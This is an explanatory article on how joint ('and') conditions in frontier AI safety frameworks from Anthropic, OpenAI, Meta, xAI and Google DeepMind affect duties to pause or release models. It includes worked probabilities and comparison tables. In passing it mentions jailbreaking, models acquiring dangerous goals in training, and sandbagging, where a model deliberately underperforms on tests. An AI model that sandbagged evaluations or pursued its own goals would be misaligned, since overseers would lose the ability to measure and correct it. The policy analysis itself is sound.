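# Conjunctive triggers in frontier AI safety frameworks: what joint conditions for stopping or releasing a model can guarantee

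## What is a conjunctive trigger, and why does it matter which action it guards?

A frontier AI safety framework is an AI developer's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within a year. At a summit in Seoul, many more companies then promised to write one. Painter (2025), policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, put the number of signatories at up to 20 in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. The frameworks are largely voluntary and change often. Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

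The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats if-then commitments as a key part of these frameworks. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take a stated action if a stated condition holds. The condition is usually a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a stop. Safeguards are the security, usage and monitoring measures meant to keep a model's risk acceptable.

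Some commitments use a conjunctive trigger, a rule that requires an action only when several conditions all hold. "Conjunction" is the term in logic for "and". The actions tend to be drastic, and they also need defining.

Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it. The developer can offer hosted access, where the model stays on computers the developer controls, or publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone can then copy and run. In a pause, the developer stops some training, deployment or internal use but expects to resume it. In November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said it would wait longer if safety progress fell short. A halt has no set end, and the developer lifts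 it only after meeting stated requirements. Painter describes the original idea behind the frameworks as roughly a halt, in which a company stops advancing its models' capabilities until its safeguards are ready.

### Karnofsky's example

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky works through one commitment in detail. It addresses the danger of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and fewer still both know how and want to. A capable enough model would give any determined user the missing knowledge.

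The commitment starts from what Karnofsky calls a tripwire capability. A model has it if its interactive coaching can give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests in his notes that the actor might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent.

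If a model has this ability, two safeguards must be in place:

- (a) the developer deploys the model only in ways that make a determined actor reliably fail to get the advice out of it;
- (b) the developer stores the model only where a terrorist individual or group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

A developer that cannot manage both should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs that the tripwire is near.

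Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the reason for asking for both conditions is that people can get around this training in two ways. Users can often talk a model out of its restrictions, which is known as jailbreaking, so (a) takes real work. Even a model that nobody could jailbreak would be unsafe if the wrong people got its weights, because they could undo the refusal training. Painter compares the two routes to a front door and a back door, where locking only one achieves very little.

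### Necessary, sufficient and joint conditions

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot occur without it. Being able to answer questions about biology is necessary for a model to act as a weapons adviser, but it is far from enough. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains that testers can therefore give a model an easier task that any real adviser would have to pass. A poor result is evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, but a good result leaves open whether the model has it.

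A condition is sufficient if it is enough on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that automates research, which can be crossed in either of two ways. One sufficient condition is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other route is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which requires two findings: Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress, and automated research could plausibly account for much of it. A doubling that came entirely from buying more chips would not count. The two routes are therefore joined by "or", but the findings within the second are joined by "and", so neither finding is sufficient alone.

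A rule is harder to trigger when its conditions are joined by "and" than when they are joined by "or". Whether that makes the rule safer depends on the action it triggers.

### The same "and", on a release and on a pause

Two rules can have the same logical form. One is "release only if A and B", where A might be that the model resists jailbreaks and B that its weights are secure. The other is "pause only if A and B", where A might be that the model has crossed a capability threshold and B that no rival has a comparable model.

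| A | B | "Release only if A and B" | "Pause only if A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | release allowed | pause |
| holds | fails | withhold | carry on |
| fails | holds | withhold | carry on |
| fails | fails | withhold | carry on |

Three of the four combinations block release under the release rule and let work continue under the pause rule. With a third condition, only one combination in eight would permit release or trigger a pause. Each condition a developer adds to a release rule makes release harder, and each one added to a pause rule makes stopping harder. These counts don't measure how likely each combination is, which is what matters in practice.

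"Release only if A and B" is the same rule as "withhold if either A or B fails", by one of De Morgan's laws. More demanding conditions for release therefore make withholding easier to trigger. OpenAI's first framework, which Karnofsky quotes in the Carnegie Endowment paper, stated its rule in both forms. It allowed deployment only of models whose risk after safeguards scored "medium" or lower. It also barred deployment if any one of its tracked kinds of risk reached "high", until safeguards had brought the level back down.

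By the same logic, "pause only if A and B" means "do not pause if either A or B fails". Frameworks more often commit the developer to pausing *if* A and B hold, without the "only". This allows the developer to pause in other cases but does not require it.

Uncertainty has the same effect if a developer treats a condition it cannot establish as false. When nobody can determine whether B is true, the release rule blocks release and the pause rule lets training continue.

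It would be wrong to conclude that every "and" in front of a pause is a loophole. Karnofsky's own commitment has one. Write X for the tripwire capability, and his rule for stopping becomes:

*pause if X, and either (a) or (b) is missing.*

Joining the two halves of the rule with "and" does not weaken protection against weapons advice. A model without the capability does not pose that danger, and both safeguards keep the danger low in a model that has the capability. Both halves describe the risk from the model itself.

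Things change when the extra condition is about something else. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause", which would let a developer stop complying if some actor outside the commitments is close to building a more capable model. This looks like an exception, but logically it is one more condition on the pause:

*pause if X, and either (a) or (b) is missing, and no such rival is close.*

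The model can now be just as dangerous as before without the rule requiring a stop. Meta's framework had a related condition when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared 12 companies. Meta committed to stopping development if safeguards failed, but only for models that "uniquely enable" a threat. The test was therefore what the model added to existing capabilities, not how much harm it could do.

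An "and" inside the exception reverses the effect again. METR drafted a narrower escape clause, which Karnofsky reproduces in a note. Under it, the developer might continue only if it has strong reason to think that others are pressing ahead with comparably dangerous models *and* it has exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. If either condition fails, the exception does not apply and the pause stands. The effect of an "and" therefore depends on what the developer does when one of the conditions fails.

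### What a developer can take back

Publishing weights is the hardest of these actions to reverse. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this for that copy. The new holder can remove the safety mechanisms and pass the result on, and the developer may never find out. Techniques exist for tracing a modified model to its origin and for watermarking weights, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) people can defeat them with some effort, and they do not recover the copy.

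However, a developer need not release a model in one step. The same framework describes intermediate options, such as giving access only to researchers, and staged release, in which the developer opens access gradually and watches what happens at each stage. A developer could require one condition before offering hosted access and many more before publishing anything.

Hosted access is easier to reverse because the developer can withdraw it, though not the answers users already have. The developer cannot withdraw a stolen model. Karnofsky's example includes storage because theft amounts to a release that the developer did not decide on.

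A developer can end a pause whenever it likes, but it may not regain the position it held before. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called his company's six-week delay "substantial" because leads in the field are short. According to WPXI, he said that American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and that they seldom lead Chinese models by more than six months to a year. A six-week pause would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six months to a year if the rival kept working at its usual speed.

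Anthropic argues from this that if one developer stopped to put safeguards in place while others went ahead without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. This could make the world less safe. Such short leads make the argument plausible, but it is a forecast by a company that would be at a disadvantage if it stopped. Anthropic also concedes in its policy that the situation has not yet arisen.

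A developer cannot undo the publication of weights that it should have kept. If it withholds weights that it could safely have published, outsiders go without real benefits, such as private local use and independent auditing, but only until the developer changes its mind. Requiring many conditions to be met before publication reduces the chance of the irreversible mistake, at the risk of making the reversible one more often.

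That general defence does not apply to a long list of conditions for a pause. A needless pause delays the developer by weeks or months and perhaps lets a rival overtake it. Failing to pause when necessary may do no harm, since the developer can stop later, provided that nobody has stolen or misused the model in the meantime. Which mistake is worse depends on how dangerous the model is and how close the rivals are, and developers and their critics disagree about both.

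### Why ask for several conditions before a costly step?

Stopping is expensive, and can be especially so for small companies. Painter recalls hearing that a start-up with 30 employees might have to take all of them off their research to reach the level of security that a framework demands. Karnofsky therefore sets a high bar for tripwires. In principle, the required safeguards should prevent more damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. He looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. Damage is one of five criteria that together form a joint test of which dangers deserve a commitment, before anyone has evaluated a model. The other four are that there is a plausible account of how the harm would come about, the safeguards are hard to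 put in place, the description is precise enough to guide the design of tests, and the capability might emerge fairly soon.

A second condition also filters out false alarms. A model can do well on a test of weapons knowledge because it memorised similar questions in training, and stopping a company's work over that would be a waste. Requiring a further sign, such as success on a new practical task, would catch the mistake. But a test can also miss an ability that, as Karnofsky points out, the model may show after different prompting or with better tools. If a pause requires positive results on both tests, one such miss is enough to prevent it.

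A conditional rule is also politically attractive because people can support it without agreeing on when, or whether, dangerous capabilities will arrive. Sceptics can accept it because they expect it to require little more than running tests, while people who expect dangerous capabilities next year can accept it because they expect it to restrict developers soon. In a passage that commenters quote in a LessWrong discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3*, Karnofsky argued that conditional pausing could win a much broader consensus than an immediate pause. That is an advantage, but part of the agreement comes from sceptics expecting that the rule will never stop anything, and this expectation becomes more reasonable as the rule includes more conditions.

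Some conditions are also outside the control of the developer that commits to them. When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in 2026, Scientific American reported that such a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and there was a credible way to show that they had slowed. Both requirements are sensible, since a pause achieves much less if rivals ignore or fake it. But no single company can meet either requirement alone, and under a rule that requires both, any leading laboratory could prevent the pause by staying out.

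Voluntary rules may also have an unwritten condition. A critic in the LessWrong discussion argued that Anthropic's earlier promise to pause really depended on whether its leadership still thought pausing was a good idea when the time came, because if they didn't, they could change the policy.

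## Which joint conditions do developers' frameworks set today?

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made any duty to delay a dangerous model depend on the state of the competition. Before that, Anthropic promised to hold such a model back regardless of what its competitors did. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists the current commitments in an appendix under three scenarios. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if necessary in two of them, and only to try to improve in the third.

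### When Anthropic is in the lead

The scenario called "Anthropic in the lead" has two conditions:

- Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model, meaning one past the policy's threshold for automated research;
- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model.

If both hold, Anthropic will require a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and will delay as needed until it has one. The delay therefore depends on a further condition, that Anthropic does not already have such an argument.

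For a model this capable, Anthropic recommends that the developer's argument show that no group of users, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. This would probably require security at about the fourth level of a scale devised by RAND, a research organisation. The developer should also show that malicious insiders would get no significant help, and Anthropic says internal controls may need to restrict even the company's chief executive. Finally, the developer should show that training has not given the model dangerous goals, or that the model is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Failing to show any one of these is a reason to delay, so here the "and" favours stopping. But Anthropic asks only for an argument "along the lines of" its recommendations, which leaves room to accept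 one that falls short somewhere.

The condition about competitors has the opposite effect. Anthropic needs clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The condition fails if even one laboratory might soon have one, or if Anthropic does not know what a secretive rival is doing. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgement. Amodei's estimate that American developers are usually a few months apart at most suggests that the condition would seldom hold, unless "soon", which Anthropic does not define, means a matter of weeks.

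A delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Clear evidence is required to start a delay, but a change of belief is enough to end it. Suppose Anthropic has stopped training and hears a rumour that a rival is three months from a comparable model. The rumour is not clear evidence, but it could lead Anthropic to stop believing it has a significant lead. The duty to delay would then end, even though the model would be as dangerous as before and the safety argument would still be missing.

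The exit condition is stricter than it looks in one respect. If Anthropic lost its clear evidence but still believed, on balance, that it was well ahead, the delay would continue, whereas it would lapse if the entry condition had to hold throughout. But outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had really changed its mind, and the clause does not require the company to give its reasons. The test also changes between entry and exit, from whether a rival will soon have such a model to whether Anthropic's lead is "significant", another undefined term.

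### When competitors are close

Anthropic may still have to delay if competitors have caught up or soon will. This applies if there is strong evidence that *all* competitors who have, or will soon have, a highly capable frontier model can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can assess it, delaying if necessary until it can do so.

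If Anthropic had three such competitors, it would need strong evidence about the safeguards at all three, and the companies would have good reason to keep some of those safeguards secret. If two competitors were careful and the third was not, the duty would not arise.

Assume that Anthropic has a highly capable model and no adequate argument for its safety. The two clauses then work out as follows.

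| State of the competition | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Yes, until it matches them |
| At least one of those competitors has not contained the risk | No |
| Anthropic cannot tell | No fixed duty; it uses its judgement |

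The third row describes the case many people worry about most, a close race in which somebody is cutting corners. Anthropic deliberately left this case out, in line with its argument against stopping alone.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report assessing the dangers its models pose and whether their benefits justify them. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and defends going ahead partly because its own marginal risk is small, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It has also committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if other developers' models make the added risk small. These requirements would not stop the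 work, even if Anthropic reported that its own model was dangerous.

Anthropic's remaining scenario, "general upleveling", applies to models of any capability. It arises when Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a risk mitigation that (1) significantly improves on Anthropic's own equivalent and (2) would cost Anthropic about the same as it cost the competitor, or less. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to reach the same standard, but will not necessarily delay anything.

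The cost condition can exclude a security measure that is much better than what Anthropic has and well within its means. This is because the condition compares the measure's cost with what the competitor spent, and does not consider the harm the measure would prevent. For example, a measure that is cheap for a developer that owns its data centres might be expensive for one that rents them.

### What counts as a highly capable model

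Both clauses that can force a delay require a highly capable model, so the threshold for automated research matters a great deal. A model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost (within a factor of five). The alternative route, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, has conditions beyond its two main findings.

Progress has to double, which Anthropic defines as fitting two years of progress at the baseline rate into one year. Its example uses "effective scaleup", which combines growth in computing power with growth in algorithmic efficiency. If each grows threefold in a normal year, the effective scaleup is 3 × 3 = 9, and two such years give 9 × 9 = 81. Progress has therefore doubled when a single year brings 81-fold growth, rather than 18-fold. Anthropic notes that making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this.

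The pace must also be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed, also without such help, over at least three generations of models. These two rates differ if research is getting harder. Suppose that progress used to run at 9-fold a year and that people working alone could now manage only 3-fold, but AI tools keep the total at 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate people could manage unaided, because a 9-fold gain equals two successive 3-fold gains (3 × 3 = 9). But progress is no faster than before, so the models have not crossed the threshold. Anthropic confirmed in its notes on version 3.4 that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it is dramatically faster than it would be without AI.

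The finding about cause is easier to make, because automation need only be a plausible explanation for a substantial part of the doubling. This is a cautious standard, since the threshold can apply before Anthropic has proved what caused the acceleration. It can also apply before the doubling has happened, as long as Anthropic expects it.

Finally, the trend should seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The wording is ambiguous about whether this is a separate condition or a consequence of the others. Anthropic's notes suggest that it adds something to the others, since they exclude steady progress because a steady trend may continue without accelerating. The company wants to catch the beginning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

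With the definition filled in, Anthropic must delay on account of a dramatic acceleration when it is in the lead and:

1. progress is, or will be, at least double what it would be without AI;
2. it is also at least double the fastest sustained rate on record;
3. automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling;
4. further acceleration seems likely;
5. there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model;
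6. Anthropic has no strong argument that it has contained the risk.

Some of the six conditions are harder to meet than others. For example, a doubling caused by automation would probably lead to further acceleration, so the fourth condition may add little to the third. If Anthropic's models could replace its researchers outright, that finding alone would take the place of the first four conditions. The condition about competitors applies either way.

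### Who decides, and what Anthropic remains free to do

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy, presumably including what counts as "soon". The two then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report.

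Anthropic also has a joint condition for outside scrutiny. It must obtain a full external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model *and* the public version is significantly redacted, meaning that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. Only one of the chief executive, the officer, the board and the trust needs to consider the redactions significant, which makes the second condition easier to meet. The trust can also request a review when neither condition holds.

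These conditions do not limit when Anthropic may stop. In a note on its April 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) said that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. The policy now adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in cases that the scenarios do not cover. The conditions are thus sufficient for a delay but not necessary for one, and the appendix is not a complete list of the occasions on which Anthropic might stop. The added wording is little use for holding the company to account, since Anthropic could strongly consider a pause, decide against it and still comply with the policy.

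### OpenAI's halt and its exception for rivals

OpenAI has two frameworks in force. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025, covers the capabilities that the company considers most dangerous. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) described the 2025 framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company was still applying the 2025 framework's thresholds in August 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the highest cybersecurity threshold.

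OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises the framework's two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and it needs sufficient safeguards during development too. If the safeguards are inadequate, OpenAI withholds the model or stops building it, and this basic rule does not depend on competitors.

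*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a commitment in OpenAI's framework to "halt further development" for Critical capability. The commitment in effect has two conditions, that OpenAI's own model has Critical capability and that it lacks sufficient safeguards. Karnofsky's rule about weapons advice has the same form. The study objects that OpenAI does not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use.

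It is harder to tell when a halt would end. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. It also complains that sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous capability, so the phrase does not specify how much assurance is enough. Without a more specific standard, a halt would last until OpenAI's leadership was satisfied.

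OpenAI's thresholds can also be demanding individually. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, one threshold for AI self-improvement requires a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace sustainable for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires the pace of progress to double. The different baselines make these figures hard to compare, but the condition about duration could matter more than either number. If OpenAI waited to see the pace sustained, months of very rapid progress would pass before the threshold applied, whereas Anthropic can act on a doubling that it only expects.

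OpenAI also applies a joint test earlier, when it chooses which dangers get thresholds. It tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement currently qualify. Long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, do not yet meet the criteria, and OpenAI is still researching them. Requiring a risk to be measurable before building a rule on it makes sense, but it means that a severe danger such as sandbagging can go without a threshold because nobody knows how to test for it.

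*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives one reading of the framework, in which OpenAI might require safeguards against a model acting on dangerous goals of its own only if the model combined High capability in a tracked area with long-range autonomy. It describes the text as too unclear to be sure, and as unclear on whether OpenAI would measure long-range autonomy at all.

Competitors enter through an exception. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It would have to meet four conditions:

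- it rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has changed;
- it publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment;
- it assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

As in METR's escape clause, each condition added to OpenAI's exception helps keep the safeguards in place. The exception also depends on what has already happened, whereas a forecast is enough to defeat Anthropic's duty to delay. A rumour about a rival's next model might end a delay at Anthropic, but it would not allow OpenAI to relax its requirements. The two companies put the burden of proof on opposite sides, so if nobody can tell what a rival has done, OpenAI's requirements stand and Anthropic's duty never begins.

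OpenAI's rule is therefore the stricter of the two on paper, but it has weak points. Being more protective than a rival means little if the rival has almost no safeguards. Once a dangerous model is freely available, a similar one may add little to the overall risk, so OpenAI could honestly reach the assessment it needs. OpenAI also does the confirming and assessing itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is skeptical that the company would keep its safeguards ahead of a rival's, but still welcomes the clause because OpenAI also undertook to share information supporting its claim to be safer. The admission would be public, which gives outsiders something to check.

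OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, leadership can also decide without the group's participation. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The critical commentary on version 2 predicted that neither the group nor the board would succeed in opposing the leadership.

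OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators, contains a simpler rule. If the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds measures that reduce the risk sufficiently. The company also reports that it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. This is a cautious way to handle an uncertain condition, but OpenAI does not promise to do it every time.

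Some definitions in this document also join conditions with "or" rather than "and". OpenAI places a model in the top, most dangerous tier for cyberattacks if it has either of two abilities. The first is using tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

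### Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also quotes the relevant clauses from the 2025 frameworks of Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind. The companies may have revised them since.

Meta's test for stopping was whether a model "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario", which is a demanding standard. One of Meta's scenarios is a fully automated attack on a large company's computer network that is protected by current best practice, carried out either quickly or at much lower cost than hiring criminals. A model that carried out most of the attack and left the rest to a skilled person might not qualify. If two companies built equally dangerous models, the second to finish could argue that its model did not "uniquely" enable the scenario. Meta aimed to reduce risk to "moderate" levels, which the study criticised it for not defining.

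Under xAI's framework, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". This is a joint condition, so a serious risk doesn't meet it if xAI thinks the benefits justify the risk. Even when both parts hold, "may" leaves the company free to do nothing. The framework is more specific about misuse, for which it sets a limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. It sets no such limit for losing control of an AI system.

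Google DeepMind had no clear joint trigger for stopping. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, associated its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, with a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". The company assessed risk "holistically" and could justify deploying a model by citing a small increase in risk relative to competitors. Version 2.0 had no such provision. Version 2.0 also named the councils responsible for approving decisions, while version 3.0 left approval to an "appropriate governance function". Such a rule is difficult to break because it requires the company to weigh several considerations without specifying in advance what it must find on any of them.

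### How promises to stop scored

In the same study, researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, tried to measure how firm these promises were. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will", and gave no credit for good practice described outside the frameworks. One researcher initially scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

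For full marks on one criterion, a company had to commit to pausing development or deployment whenever it could not *show* that its safeguards met the required level, and to continue the pause until they did. It also had to explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable, and how it would withdraw a model already in use. The criterion thus placed the burden of proof on the developer.

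| Score for putting development on hold | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
| 0% | Cohere |

On the study's scale, 50 percent means that a framework addresses the matter moderately but with important gaps. No company scored higher than that on its promises to stop, and the median was 25 percent. The median overall score was lower, at 18 percent, so these promises were not the weakest part of the frameworks. This criterion accounts for only 3.25 percent of the overall score when the study's weights are multiplied out.

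The scores are too coarse to separate clauses that differ substantially. xAI's heavily hedged "may" received the same score as OpenAI's commitment to halt, perhaps because xAI at least described shutting down a system, while OpenAI did not address withdrawing one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that the scoring involves judgement and measures whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could score well by promising to pause at a threshold so high that it would never reach it. SaferAI had also helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework.

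Anthropic's score of 50 percent is out of date because it refers to version 2.2 of the policy, which still committed the company to pausing training whether or not competitors did. Version 3.4 would probably score lower on this criterion, since failing to show that safeguards are adequate no longer leads to a pause by itself.

The researchers were particularly concerned about clauses that measure risk against competitors, because if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls as well. They also reported the opposing view of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. The clauses in Anthropic's appendix and OpenAI's exception are different attempts to deal with this problem.

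### The clauses side by side

The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI describe frameworks in use in mid-2026, and the rest describe the 2025 texts.

| Action | Conditions | Standard of evidence | Who judges | How the obligation ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic:** delay while in the lead | Highly capable model exists or is imminent; no competitor will soon have one; no strong safety argument yet | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Strong argument made, or Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
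| **Anthropic:** delay to match safer competitors | Highly capable model; all competitors at that level, or soon to reach it, can show that they have contained the risk; Anthropic's safeguards are weaker | "Strong evidence" about competitors | Same | Anthropic matches them, as far as it can tell |
| **Anthropic:** make an effort to improve a safeguard | Competitor's measure is significantly better; Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" | Same | Anthropic meets the standard; no delay required |
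| **OpenAI:** withhold deployment | High capability; safeguards insufficient | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards become sufficient |
| **OpenAI:** halt development | Critical capability; safeguards insufficient | Same phrase, with no detailed standard for Critical models in version 2 | Same | Safeguards become sufficient |
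| **OpenAI:** lower its requirements (optional) | Rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards; all four conditions of the exception hold | "Rigorously confirm" the change in risk | Same | No obligation to lower them; safeguards must stay above the rival's |
| **Meta:** stop development | Model uniquely enables a threat scenario; safeguards fail | Not quantified | Meta's leadership | Risk falls to "moderate" levels |
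| **xAI:** shut down a system (optional) | Risk is material; risk is unjustifiable | Not specified | Not clearly assigned | Shutdown is temporary; no test for resuming quoted |
| **Google DeepMind:** deploy on the basis of marginal risk (optional) | Holistic assessment, which may include risk relative to competitors | No stated method | "Appropriate governance function" | No duty to stop attached |

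## What can a list of joint conditions guarantee?

The rule "act only if all of these conditions hold" guarantees that a developer who follows it and judges every condition correctly will never act while any condition fails. A pause rule worded as "act *if* all of these conditions hold" instead guarantees that such a developer will pause whenever every condition holds.

What a list of joint conditions can guarantee depends on which conditions are on it. Suppose a developer releases a model only if the model resists jailbreaks and its weights are secure. If both conditions hold but training has given the model dangerous goals of its own, the developer can release a dangerous model without breaking its rule. A pause rule can fail if it includes a condition that has no bearing on the danger, because the developer can carry on with a model it should have stopped while that condition is unmet.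 Either rule also restricts only the action it names. A release rule leaves the developer free to use the model inside the company, and a pause in training leaves existing models in use.

Even with the right list, the developer can misjudge a condition. This can cause a missed trigger, where the rule does not call for a warranted action, or a false trigger, where it calls for an unwarranted one. The calculations below assume that the list is right, meaning that the action is warranted exactly when every condition holds.

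### Three conditions, each judged with 90 percent accuracy

Suppose a rule has three conditions and the developer judges each one correctly 90 percent of the time, whether it holds or fails. Suppose also that the judgements are independent, so a mistake about one condition doesn't change the chance of a mistake about another. The chance that the rule fires is then the product of the chances that the developer judges each condition to hold.

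| True state | Calculation | Chance that the rule fires |
|---|---|---|
| All three hold | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 72.9% |
| One fails | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 8.1% |
| Two fail | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.9% |
| All three fail | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.1% |

Each judgement is wrong one time in ten, but the rule misses 27.1 percent of the cases in which it should trigger. False triggers are much rarer. This balance suits a release rule, where a miss means withholding a safe model for a while. A pause rule with the same miss rate would let the developer carry on in more than a quarter of the cases that called for a stop.

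Misses become more common as the list grows. A clause that requires something of *all* competitors, like Anthropic's clause about their safety measures, adds a condition for each competitor. When there are five competitors and all of them qualify, the rule fires only 59 percent of the time, even before counting any condition about the developer's own model. To bring that back to 90 percent, the developer would have to judge each competitor with about 98 percent accuracy, which would be hard when some of them are secretive.

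In practice, a developer's accuracy may also depend on whether a condition holds. A developer that insists on clear evidence might recognise a condition only 60 percent of the time when it holds, but wrongly accept it only 1 percent of the time when it fails. A rule that requires three such conditions triggers falsely at most 0.36 percent of the time, but it triggers in only 21.6 percent of the cases in which it should.

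### When the conditions are not independent

If three conditions are independent and each has an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 51.2 percent. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent.

Imagine 100 equally likely futures, with each condition failing in 20 of them. If the failures never overlap, they take up 60 futures and leave 40 in which everything holds. If all the failures fall in the same 20 futures, 80 remain. These limits are known as the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For *m* conditions with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, they are:

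*max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ the smallest of the p's*

*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) uses bounds of this kind when nobody can defend a particular assumption about how the uncertainties are related, but they are often too wide to be useful. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, point out that the lower bound is zero whenever the average probability of the *m* conditions is below 1 − 1/*m*. For five conditions that cut-off is 80 percent, so five conditions that each hold with 80 percent probability might never all hold at once.

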